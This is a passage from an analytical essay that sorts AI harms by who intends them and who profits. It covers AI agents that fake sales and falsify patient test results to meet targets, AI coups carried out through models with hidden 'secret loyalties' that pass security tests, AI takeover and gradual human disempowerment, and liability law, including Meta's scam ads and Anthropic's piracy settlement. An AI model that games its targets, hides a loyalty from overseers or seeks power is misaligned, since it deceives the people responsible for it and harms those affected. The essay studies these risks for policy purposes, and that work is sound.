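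As with X-corp's managers, if the owners learned of the sham sales and kept the target for the sake of the figures, they would intend the fraud. It would then be closer to misuse than to misalignment.

### Harm as the system's own means

The failure test also works for the agents. Without the altered test results, the recruiting agent would have invited 30 patients and missed its target of 50, so the false records were the agent's means of reaching the target. If real patients had fallen ill because the trial did not suit them, their illness would have been a side effect, since it would not have helped the agent reach the target.

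*CoffeeBench* comes closer to the causal definition of intention, which depends on whether an agent would still act the same way if the act no longer served its goal. When Astra had a revenue target, it proposed a sham sale to its rival, Sonnet, on the first day. It never contacted Sonnet when it had no target, so the proposals evidently served the target.

Both cases would probably count as intentional under the MIT repository's codes, which Sidhu and colleagues trace to Roman Yampolskiy's taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI. They are still classed as unintended in the grid, which has the advantage of keeping attention on those who can be fined, sued or persuaded.

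It also hides a difference that matters for safety. An agent pursuing a target might look for another route when someone blocks it, which a hidden flaw like the one that shut down the hospital's computers does not do. A safeguard against such an agent therefore has to be as hard to defeat as one against the poisoner. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on the plans available to them. An agent that instead weighs a rule against its target may break the rule whenever the target is important enough.

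The agents also responded to incentives in some ways, which the grid would not predict for a harm that nobody intends. In another version of *CoffeeBench*, where the target was net income, two Astra agents traded at inflated prices in all three runs when the accounting rules let them keep the false profit. They did so in only one of three runs when the rules wrote down overpriced stock at the end. Removing the gain discouraged them much as it might discourage a scam caller. The audit warning could have worked for the same reason, but a plain prohibition worked just as well, so the agents may simply have been following instructions.

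### Where the cells change

The table sorts each party's part in the harm separately and shows how the three meanings of profit apply to it.

| Party | Intends the harm? | Gains from the harm? | Gains from the activity? | Saves on precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State hackers | Yes | Yes, in money or secrets | No | No |
| Attackers with a cause | Yes | Only if they win influence | No | No |
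| Students who make cruel images | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seller who markets a nudify app for abuse | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, by not checking consent |
| Provider of a misused general tool | No | Hardly | Yes | If it skipped a reasonable check |
| Developer of a misaligned system | No | Usually not | Yes | If it skipped a reasonable check |
| Owner of an agent that fakes sales | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

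The definition of profit doesn't change how people who intend harm are classified, except for attackers with a cause, who change cells only if they win influence. Scammers and state hackers profit from the harm itself, and cruel students don't profit in any sense.

The provider of a misused tool and the developer of a misaligned system change cells depending on what counts as profit. If only gains from the harm count, both belong in the cell for harms that nobody intends or profits from. If savings from skipped precautions count too, each moves to the unintended and profitable cell whenever it skipped a check it should have made. If income from the activity also counted, even a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution would move there.

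The agent's faked sales belong in the unintended and profitable cell for its owner under any of the three meanings. Only a different rule about intention would change that. If the agent's own aims counted, the fake sales would be intended and profitable, like the scam call.

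## Power concentration and gradual disempowerment

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment can both begin when the people who run companies, armies and governments no longer need as many other people. It is harder to say who wants such society-wide changes, or who gains from them, than to name the business that profits when an AI agent fakes sales.

The grid doesn't neatly separate power concentration from gradual disempowerment. A general who uses AI to seize a country intends the harm and profits from it, while a slow drift into disempowerment is unintended and may profit nobody. But a slow drift can still make some people very powerful, and writers disagree about intention, as the MIT repository's near-even split on power centralization shows.

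### Why rulers have needed other people

Anyone who wanted to rule a country has so far needed many people's help. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and that it can't do too much harm to the part of the population those people come from. If AI systems did this work instead, people could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to do it.

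A lead in capability would add to this. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how one country or company could get far ahead of the rest. It might build up a lead over years, pull away suddenly if its AI began to improve itself, or take over other people's systems by hacking or force. A few companies already dominate the hardware. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

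A large market share is not yet power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or ideological.
2. They use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
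3. The result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A dominant chipmaker that still has to obey courts and regulators has not disempowered the majority. A brutal government has disempowered the majority, but it is not entrenched if a revolt could bring it down. Dictators have usually had to keep their generals and ministers loyal, and each dictator eventually died. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could remove both limits, because a leader could act through obedient AI systems instead of a ruling circle, and the values built into those systems could outlast him.

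Stead and Hobbs's definition covers both intended and unintended harms. It includes a coup, whose leader wants others to lose influence. It also includes a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all the economic benefit because of how the market works, perhaps without wanting anyone to lose influence.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. In outline, they reason as follows:

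1. A coup normally needs many people to take part or at least to stand aside.
2. AI systems may become able to replace most of those people, and to outdo human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design.
3. A few people may control what those systems do.
4. Those few could then seize power with hardly any human help.

They describe several ways to get this control. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Senior people in a government or an AI company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them. Someone could also build systems with a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve somebody else.

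Suppose the head of an AI company trains the model that runs an army's robots so that it will one day take his orders. The robots might pass every security test, and the army would deploy them believing that they obeyed its commanders. If the company used that model to help build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Such robots would look misaligned to the army, but the head of the company intends the harm and profits from it. An investigator who found a hidden aim in a military robot would still have to determine whether a person had put it there or it had arisen by accident in training.

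Davidson draws a parallel between coups of this kind and a takeover by AI itself. In both, people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power. In a takeover, the AI turns out to be misaligned and to seek power for itself, whereas in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it. The same capabilities would make both possible, and tests for hidden aims might help to prevent both. Yet the grid separates them completely if the developer of the misaligned AI took every reasonable precaution, because the coup is intended and profitable and the takeover is neither.

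One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and he couldn't easily use people to keep those systems under control. If the AI systems kept the power, he would have intended the harm but gained nothing from it. This is another reason to distinguish what people expect to gain from what they actually gain.

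The argument depends on AI that can replace nearly everyone whose refusal would matter. An army whose drones need human mechanics still needs those mechanics to cooperate. Even once AI can replace such workers, developers could share capable systems widely, check those systems for secret loyalties or build AI that refuses unlawful orders.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a similar outcome could come about without anyone plotting it. They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, fight and pay taxes, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever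 seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying a customer with coffee, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work too. If AI systems did all this work, less money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon replace, which would speed up the shift to AI.

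Workers might not notice the danger at first. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep one going without any followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of AI systems helping to pass on a pattern. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a moody and sometimes manipulative character called "Sydney". Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting were enough to bring out a similar character in Meta's Llama 3.1.

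Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil money and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also listen less.

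Norway complicates this comparison. A commenter on Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* pointed out that oil wealth did not make Norway significantly more authoritarian, but acknowledged that this was a single case and that oil was far from being its whole economy. Norway also still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it shows that a rich democracy can survive a windfall but is weak evidence about what happens when a state stops needing its people.

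Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences for their art but little influence over the states around them. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

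Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their wealth to influence the state, which could make it harder for voters to use the state to protect people from the market. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. And if people came to live on state payments, they would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on their taxes, so the payments might not last.

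Dependence on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive: they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions without meeting either condition. For example, shareholders let a manager run their company because they can dismiss him. The danger is that people keep the formal right to dismiss an AI system long after they can no longer manage without it.

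Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues list things people already do for ordinary reasons: states compete in AI research, companies oppose some AI regulation to protect future profits, and some people try to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. Most of these plans would work just as well if humanity kept its influence, so under the failure test, losing that influence is at most a foreseen side effect. The companies are a partial exception because they want to weaken one check on themselves, though not to disempower people in general.

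### The production web

Critch and Russell imagine how such a drift might go in their story of the "production web". Competing companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost their entire job, and it spreads through nearly every industry. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any work faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their rivals' prices.

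Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because those deals close faster. Those in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing eventually form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their objectives are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

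By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on these companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best case, people shut the network down and then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case, they die out before they can organise a defence.

Critch and Russell explain that this ending came about because the technology spread while it was helping its users, competition pushed companies to hand over control, and people never agreed on when to slow down. Once the companies could buy from and sell to one another, they had no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

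The story leaves some questions open. The companies presumably have shareholders, who also need water, and it is unclear why governments wait so long to act. Critch and Russell partly answer this by pointing to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and ran but still found very hard to regulate once they had grown large.

### Drift or design?

Hadshar's diagram sorts cases by whether humans or AI systems hold power and whether anyone sought that power. It includes both a dictator's coup, in which a human deliberately takes power, and the production web, in which AI systems end up in control through what she calls an "emergent" process, one that nobody plans. Both axes are spectrums, so she doubts that strict boundaries between the categories are worth enforcing.

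A commenter objected that the distinction between power-seeking and emergent processes makes no sense. They argued that anything that survives has to gain some control over its future, so every lasting system seeks power. On this view, a market that slowly displaces people seeks power just as much as a dictator does, and the axis really measures how long the process takes.

Hadshar agreed that "emergent" was a vague term, but she thought the difference was whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power, not how fast it happens. A group of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to weaken a democracy and then seize power over the rest of the world, which would be slow but entirely deliberate. Or companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone had a defence against it, because competitive pressure kept them from holding back. That could disempower most people within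 months without anyone planning it.

Her answer is close to the failure test and deals with most of the objection. A market may behave as if it were seeking control, but it has no plan that would fail if people kept their influence. The commenter's broad sense of "power-seeking" might help predict a market's behavior, but it doesn't help a court decide whom to punish.

Her test still leaves difficult cases. Suppose an executive buys up computing capacity to beat his competitors, and his company grows so large that no government can control it. He was seeking some kind of power, but his plan to beat his competitors would still have worked if governments had kept their ability to control the company, so their loss of control is a side effect. If he then pays for a campaign to abolish the regulator, he does intend to weaken it. He has moved along Hadshar's spectrum, so each of his actions can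 be sorted separately, though it may be impossible to sort his career as a whole.

Drift can also make a deliberate seizure of power easier. Hadshar discusses researcher Nora Ammann's idea that the main danger is the weakening of checks such as elections, courts, rival armies and public access to the truth. Events might move so fast that elections came too late to matter, without anyone intending it, and an ambitious president would then face one fewer obstacle. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) similarly explores how harms such as disinformation and growing inequality could worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. A propagandist intends the disinformation, and an employer may only want cheaper labour, but neither has to want the catastrophe.

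Hadshar also separates power concentration from a *power shift*, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. The production web looks like a power shift, because nobody in the story seizes control and it is not obvious that anyone, human or otherwise, holds most of the power at the end.

### Ten firms that automate

An invented example shows how people who each act sensibly can all end up worse off. Ten firms are deciding whether to automate. A firm that automates gains 3 but costs all ten firms, including itself, 0.5 each, perhaps because its former workers buy less from all of them.

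If *k* of the other firms have automated, a firm gets 3 − 0.5(*k* + 1) by automating and −0.5*k* by holding back. Automating is better by 2.5 whatever the others do, so every firm automates. Each then gets 3 − 5 = −2, instead of the 0 it would have had if none had automated.

| Firms that have automated | Each automated firm | Each other firm | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
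| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | −12 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

Someone benefits from each step, even though no one benefits from the process as a whole. Early firms also gain before they lose. The first firm to automate is initially 2.5 ahead, breaks even once six firms have automated, and ends 2 behind. If the process took 40 years, that firm's first owners might sell their shares or die while they were still ahead.

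This makes the harm hard to place in the grid, because each firm's decision is profitable but the outcome profits nobody. Nobody gains from the harm itself, since every firm would have 3 instead of −2 if the automation continued without the costs. Each firm does save something by not holding back, but holding back alone is hardly a precaution to expect of a reasonable firm. The firm would give up 2.5 and spare each of the others only 0.5, while its nine rivals carried on. An agreement that bound all ten would leave each of them 2 better off.

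The result changes for a company outside the trap. Suppose another company sells the automation software, makes 1 on each sale and bears the same cost of 0.5 whenever a firm automates. After ten sales, it is 5 ahead. Its financial gain comes from the sales, not from the harm, and it would have 10 if the harm vanished. Power works differently because it is relative. If everyone else loses influence, a company that keeps its own can get its way more often, and it would lose that advantage if the others recovered. Anyone who stays powerful while the rest are disempowered therefore gains from the harm itself, even if they never wanted it.

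### Owners who gain throughout

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence once their work has no value, but he thinks some people would almost certainly stay powerful. He argues that the owners of capital are people, so they would receive all income if AI systems earned no wages. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could copy them until their pay fell to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it heavily.

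Davidson also asks how the people at the top would lose control. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the biggest AI companies are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. If their AI systems were aligned, those systems would truthfully warn them of what was coming. He guesses that the disempowerment of *everyone*, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

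His number is only a guess, but his argument places much of gradual disempowerment in a different cell, the one for unintended but profitable harms. An elite could end up with nearly all the power just by letting competition continue. Nobody would have plotted against the majority, but the elite would gain from the majority's loss of influence.

The largest owners may also come to hold a growing share of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes grow faster than small ones because rich people save more of their income and can earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, American universities that started with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns. Someone with a modest pension fund might stay comfortable but lose nearly all influence.

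Others doubt that ownership would protect even the rich. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that people might live as a class of investors on the output of an AI economy, but argues that this would not happen by default in a competitive economy. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, made a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth, and that kings who had once owned everything became figureheads.

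Those aristocrats and kings lost influence to other people, so their history shows that owners can lose control, but not that everyone can at once. Davidson tries to construct a case in which everyone does. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who let these systems run more of their affairs get ahead of their neighbours, while a growing share of the world's resources goes to activities that are worthless to humans. These people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and prefer AI advisers that play down the danger. Sensible investors who hold back fall behind, much like the firm that refuses to automate. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

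He also objects to treating every handover of decisions as a loss, because a well-aligned system might govern better than selfish or incompetent people, and refusing to use it could be a serious mistake. Collins (2026) notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that research since the 1950s has shown statistical predictions beating human judgement in some fields, but he can also see competition driving people out of decisions altogether. The ten firms example shows how both can be true, since each handover can be an improvement for whoever makes it.

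### Would people resist?

Davidson adds that people could respond to a gradual problem as it appeared. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further, arguing that a quiet slide into disempowerment is unlikely. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, not the strikes, movements and conflicts that might slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals to organise better than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

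He also doubts that the whole world would change in the same way. The European Union's stronger social protections might absorb the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could control both AI and public debate about it more tightly than the US government does.

This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but resistance can fail. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. If so, people would have to resist early, while they still had something to withhold.

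Resistance could also turn a gradual loss of influence into a deliberate seizure of power. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, facing movements of people who have lost their jobs and autonomy. A government that had only allowed automation to happen would then have to choose a side. If it crushed the protests, it would be deliberately taking away the protesters' influence in order to protect the AI industry.

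Some evidence suggests that people may welcome the loss of influence, at least on a small scale. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for *situational disempowerment*, in which a conversation risks leaving someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Asking for and taking advice did not count in itself. The potential for severe disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but it became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it.

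The researchers measured the potential for harm but did not follow users to see whether harm occurred. Also, a person who lets a chatbot write their messages to a partner has not lost influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues still see a connection, because people less able to form and act on their own values will be less able to steer institutions by them. The users' ratings also count against a simple version of Jedlička's argument, since people are unlikely to rebel against something they enjoy.

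### Could peaceful disempowerment be good?

Matthew Barnett questions whether the loss of human influence would be bad. In January 2025, in the discussion below Kulveit's forum post about the paper, he used the aristocracy to make the opposite point from Duvenaud's. Aristocrats lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, but many did not become worse off, and most other people eventually benefited. He argued that AI systems could similarly grow more powerful than humans and still trade with them peacefully, to the advantage of both.

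Barnett adds that AI systems may matter morally. Most people think it is good for children to grow up, become independent and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. He thinks the same could be true of AI systems, and that a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth having even if humans had relatively little power in it.

Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade if machines could do almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could own land, businesses and investments, and live off them as retired people do now. The law could protect them too. Any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it, because the law protects them.

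Turner was not persuaded, and pointed out that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He also suspected that AI systems would earn higher returns on their capital than people could, and would eventually own all of it. Barnett's comparison with retired people is weak for a related reason. Judges and police officers expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who live on pensions, but AI systems would not automatically have such reasons to respect human property.

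Kulveit and colleagues would count humanity's loss of influence as a harm even if people remained comfortable, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards goals it chose. Asking who intends a harm and who profits from it can't settle this disagreement, because someone who agrees with Barnett would see no harm to sort unless people also became poorer or less safe.

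## When liability works

Liability prevents harm by making it expensive, so it works only on someone who stands to lose more by paying than they gain by going ahead. In the simplest economic model, a party holds back if

*G* < *p* × min(*D*, *A*)

Here *G* is what the party gains by going ahead instead of holding back, *p* is the chance that it ends up paying damages, *D* is the amount a court would order, and *A* is the total it has available to pay. The formula takes the smaller of *D* and *A* because nobody can pay more than they have. For a company that skips a safety test, *G* is what the test would have cost. For a scam caller, *G* is the victim's money minus the cost of the call.

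Suppose a company could save $2 million by releasing a chatbot without a test that would prevent injuries. If it skips the test, there is a 10% chance that the chatbot injures people and a court orders the company to pay them $50 million. The company has $200 million, so it could pay. Skipping the test would mean paying $5 million on average to save $2 million, so the company runs the test. The table shows what happens when one figure changes at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars.

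| What changes | Gain | Chance of paying | Damages | Assets | Expected payment | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 10% | 50 | 200 | 5 | Yes |
| The test costs more | 6 | 10% | 50 | 200 | 5 | No |
| Few victims can prove the cause | 2 | 3% | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | No |
| The court undervalues the injuries | 2 | 10% | 15 | 200 | 1.5 | No |
| The company is small | 2 | 10% | 50 | 15 | 1.5 | No |

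An economist would say the company is right to skip the test when it costs $6 million, because it prevents only $5 million of harm on average. In the last three rows, the test is still worth running, but the company no longer bears enough of the harm to have a financial reason to run it.

The formula treats a company as one person who knows the odds. Real managers may underestimate the chance of a lawsuit, or expect to have left by the time a court decides it.

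### Four ways to charge for harm

Under *negligence*, a party pays only if it took less care than a reasonable party would have. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts can add *punitive damages* to the victim's compensation, usually when the conduct was malicious or reckless. They can also order a *surrender of profits*, which requires the party to hand over what it gained, regardless of how much the victim lost.

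Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that both rules lead to the same level of care if courts set the standard of care correctly, but they differ in how much of the activity continues. For example, if a self-driving taxi service is worth 5 a month to its company, proper care might cost 3 and the injuries that still happen might cost an average of 4. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care doesn't have to pay for the injuries, so it keeps 2 and continues the service. Under strict liability, it has to pay for both, a total of 7, so it closes the service. Negligence therefore removes only the profit from skimping on care, while strict liability can also remove the profit from the activity itself.

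Under strict liability or negligence, a court has to measure the harm, but negligence also requires it to decide how much care was reasonable and find out how much the company took. Shavell points out that a court can't hold people to precautions it can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. AI developers make many decisions that a court can't observe, including how hard their staff look for flaws before a release. Strict liability gives them a reason to look harder even if no court could check.

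Punitive damages can make up for victims who never sue or can't prove their case. In the table, weak proof cut the chance of paying from 10% to 3%. If the court raised the damages from $50 million to about $167 million, that would bring the expected payment back to $5 million. Making the company surrender its profits would deter it much less. Like the scam caller whom the police rarely catch, the company would usually keep its $2 million, losing it at most one time in ten, so it would still skip the test.

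### Charging for the harm or for the gain

Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim...*, argue that when someone does harm for profit, it is usually better to charge them for the harm than to take away the profit, because courts make mistakes.

Suppose an act causes harm of 100 and gains the injurer 10. If a court bases damages on the gain but estimates it at 9, the injurer still comes out ahead by 1. If the court bases damages on the harm and estimates it at 90, the injurer loses 80. The second error is ten times as large, but the act is still unprofitable. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a court values a $1,000 gain at $950, so the injurer goes ahead and makes $50 whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000.

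They also calculate the effect across a million imaginary people who could each commit a harmful act. The gain and the harm vary independently from $1 to $100. If only the people whose gain exceeds the harm go ahead, total gains exceed total harm by $16.665 million. If the court can misjudge each amount by up to a dollar, and people know in advance which mistake it will make, this surplus falls by 32% when negligent people pay their gain, but by less than 1% when they pay for the harm. Even if the court can be wrong about the harm by as much as $25, and about the gain by only $1, the surplus falls by 4% when they pay for the harm and by 35% when they pay their gain.

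These figures come from invented people and depend on how the gains and harms vary, and few companies could predict a court's error to the dollar. But Polinsky and Shavell reach the same ranking when nobody can predict the errors, and they give another reason that doesn't depend on errors. If an act gains someone $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm, surrendering the gain whenever harm occurs costs $50 on average, so the act is still profitable. Paying for the harm costs $250 on average, which is more than the gain. Most AI products resemble this case, since a company profits from every release and only some releases hurt anyone.

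Polinsky and Shavell accept that the gain is sometimes easier to measure than the harm. A regulator may know what a factory saved by not installing pollution equipment but not how many people fell ill. The cost of a consent check would appear in a voice-cloning company's budget, while the losses from fraud are scattered among strangers. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that charging the gain plus a margin for error might then work well under negligence. It would also keep awards lower, which matters because lawsuits are expensive. In the figures they cite, American injury cases other than car accidents generated nearly a dollar of legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability.

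Their argument limits how a court can use the grid's question about profit. If a company profits from a harm, there is a motive that liability must overcome, but the size of the profit is a poor guide to what the company should pay. The argument is strongest for harms that are profitable and unintended, where a small saving can cause an enormous loss. It is weaker for theft, because the thief's gain and the victim's financial loss are the same money. A court that undervalued either by $100 would let a scam caller keep $100.

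### Meta's scam advertisements

Outsiders seldom see a company compare its income from a harm with the likely penalties, but Reuters found such a comparison in documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the November 2025 report. Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. Meta charged higher rates to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Users who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software chooses ads based on users' interests.

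One document projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's revenue for 2024, or $16 billion. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called this estimate rough and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected figure. A narrower estimate put revenue from scam advertisements that posed a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which these advertisements would earn in less than two months at that rate.

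Revenue overstates Meta's gain from the harm, because honest advertisers would buy some of the ad space if the scams disappeared. But even if they replaced three-quarters of the income, Meta would still lose $1.75 billion a year. The expected penalties don't include lawsuits by victims, although US law shields platforms from many suits over what other people post.

The documents also suggest that Meta responded to the risk of having to pay. It planned to focus enforcement on countries where it feared regulators would soon act. According to one document, its leaders had decided to do more only when regulators were about to force them to. Stone denied that this was company policy. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

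Meta was able to prevent some scam advertising. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% worldwide in 18 months.

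Meta's part in these scams belongs in the grid's unintended and profitable cell, where the suggested tool is liability. Liability may well be the right tool, but if Meta's estimates were accurate, the payments it faced were too small to make stopping worthwhile.

### Anthropic's pirated books

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, faced a much larger bill relative to what it had saved. It downloaded pirated books to train its models, and authors sued. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement. According to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), this comes to about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them.

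Anthropic skipped the precaution of buying the books. At an assumed $30 a copy, all 482,000 would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement. On cost alone, even a 1% chance of such a settlement should have persuaded the company to buy them. It may have cared more about time, since buying and scanning half a million books takes longer than downloading them. The settlement doesn't closely match what authors lost. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of any loss, which gives a company a strong reason to settle.

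Other developers can avoid this liability cheaply. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that an earlier ruling in the case held that companies may train on books they bought lawfully but not on pirated ones. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement itself sets no precedent, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against it.

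### Companies that can't pay

Anthropic was able to pay $1.5 billion. Lawyers call a party *judgment proof* if it can't pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not build the plant if it had to bear the whole loss.

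Shavell finds that negligence works better than strict liability when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an accident would do harm of 100, and care costing 4 would cut its chance from 10% to 5%. A careless company with assets of 60 expects to pay 6. Under strict liability, taking care would cost 4 and leave an expected payment of 3, for a total of 7, so the company stays careless. Under negligence, taking care costs 4 and removes its liability, so the company takes care. If it had assets of 100, strict liability would work too, because carelessness would cost 10 and care 9.

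Lawmakers can make companies buy insurance, but Shavell warns that this can backfire. If insurers can see how careful companies are, they can charge careless ones more. If they can't, a fully insured company may take less care than before, because its insurer pays for the harm. An AI insurer could probably check whether a developer ran a standard set of tests, but would find it harder to judge how seriously the developer took the results. Lawmakers could also require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude some small companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst accident. Shavell's other options include making owners or parent companies pay, regulating safety directly and, as a last resort, imposing criminal penalties.

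Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, lost most of its value in three years. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In December, the winning bidder for its platform offered just over $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to its technology (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

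Several families sued Character.AI over their children's suicides. Megan Garcia's 2024 complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was settling with families. Kentucky sued it the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first case a state has brought over harm from a chatbot.

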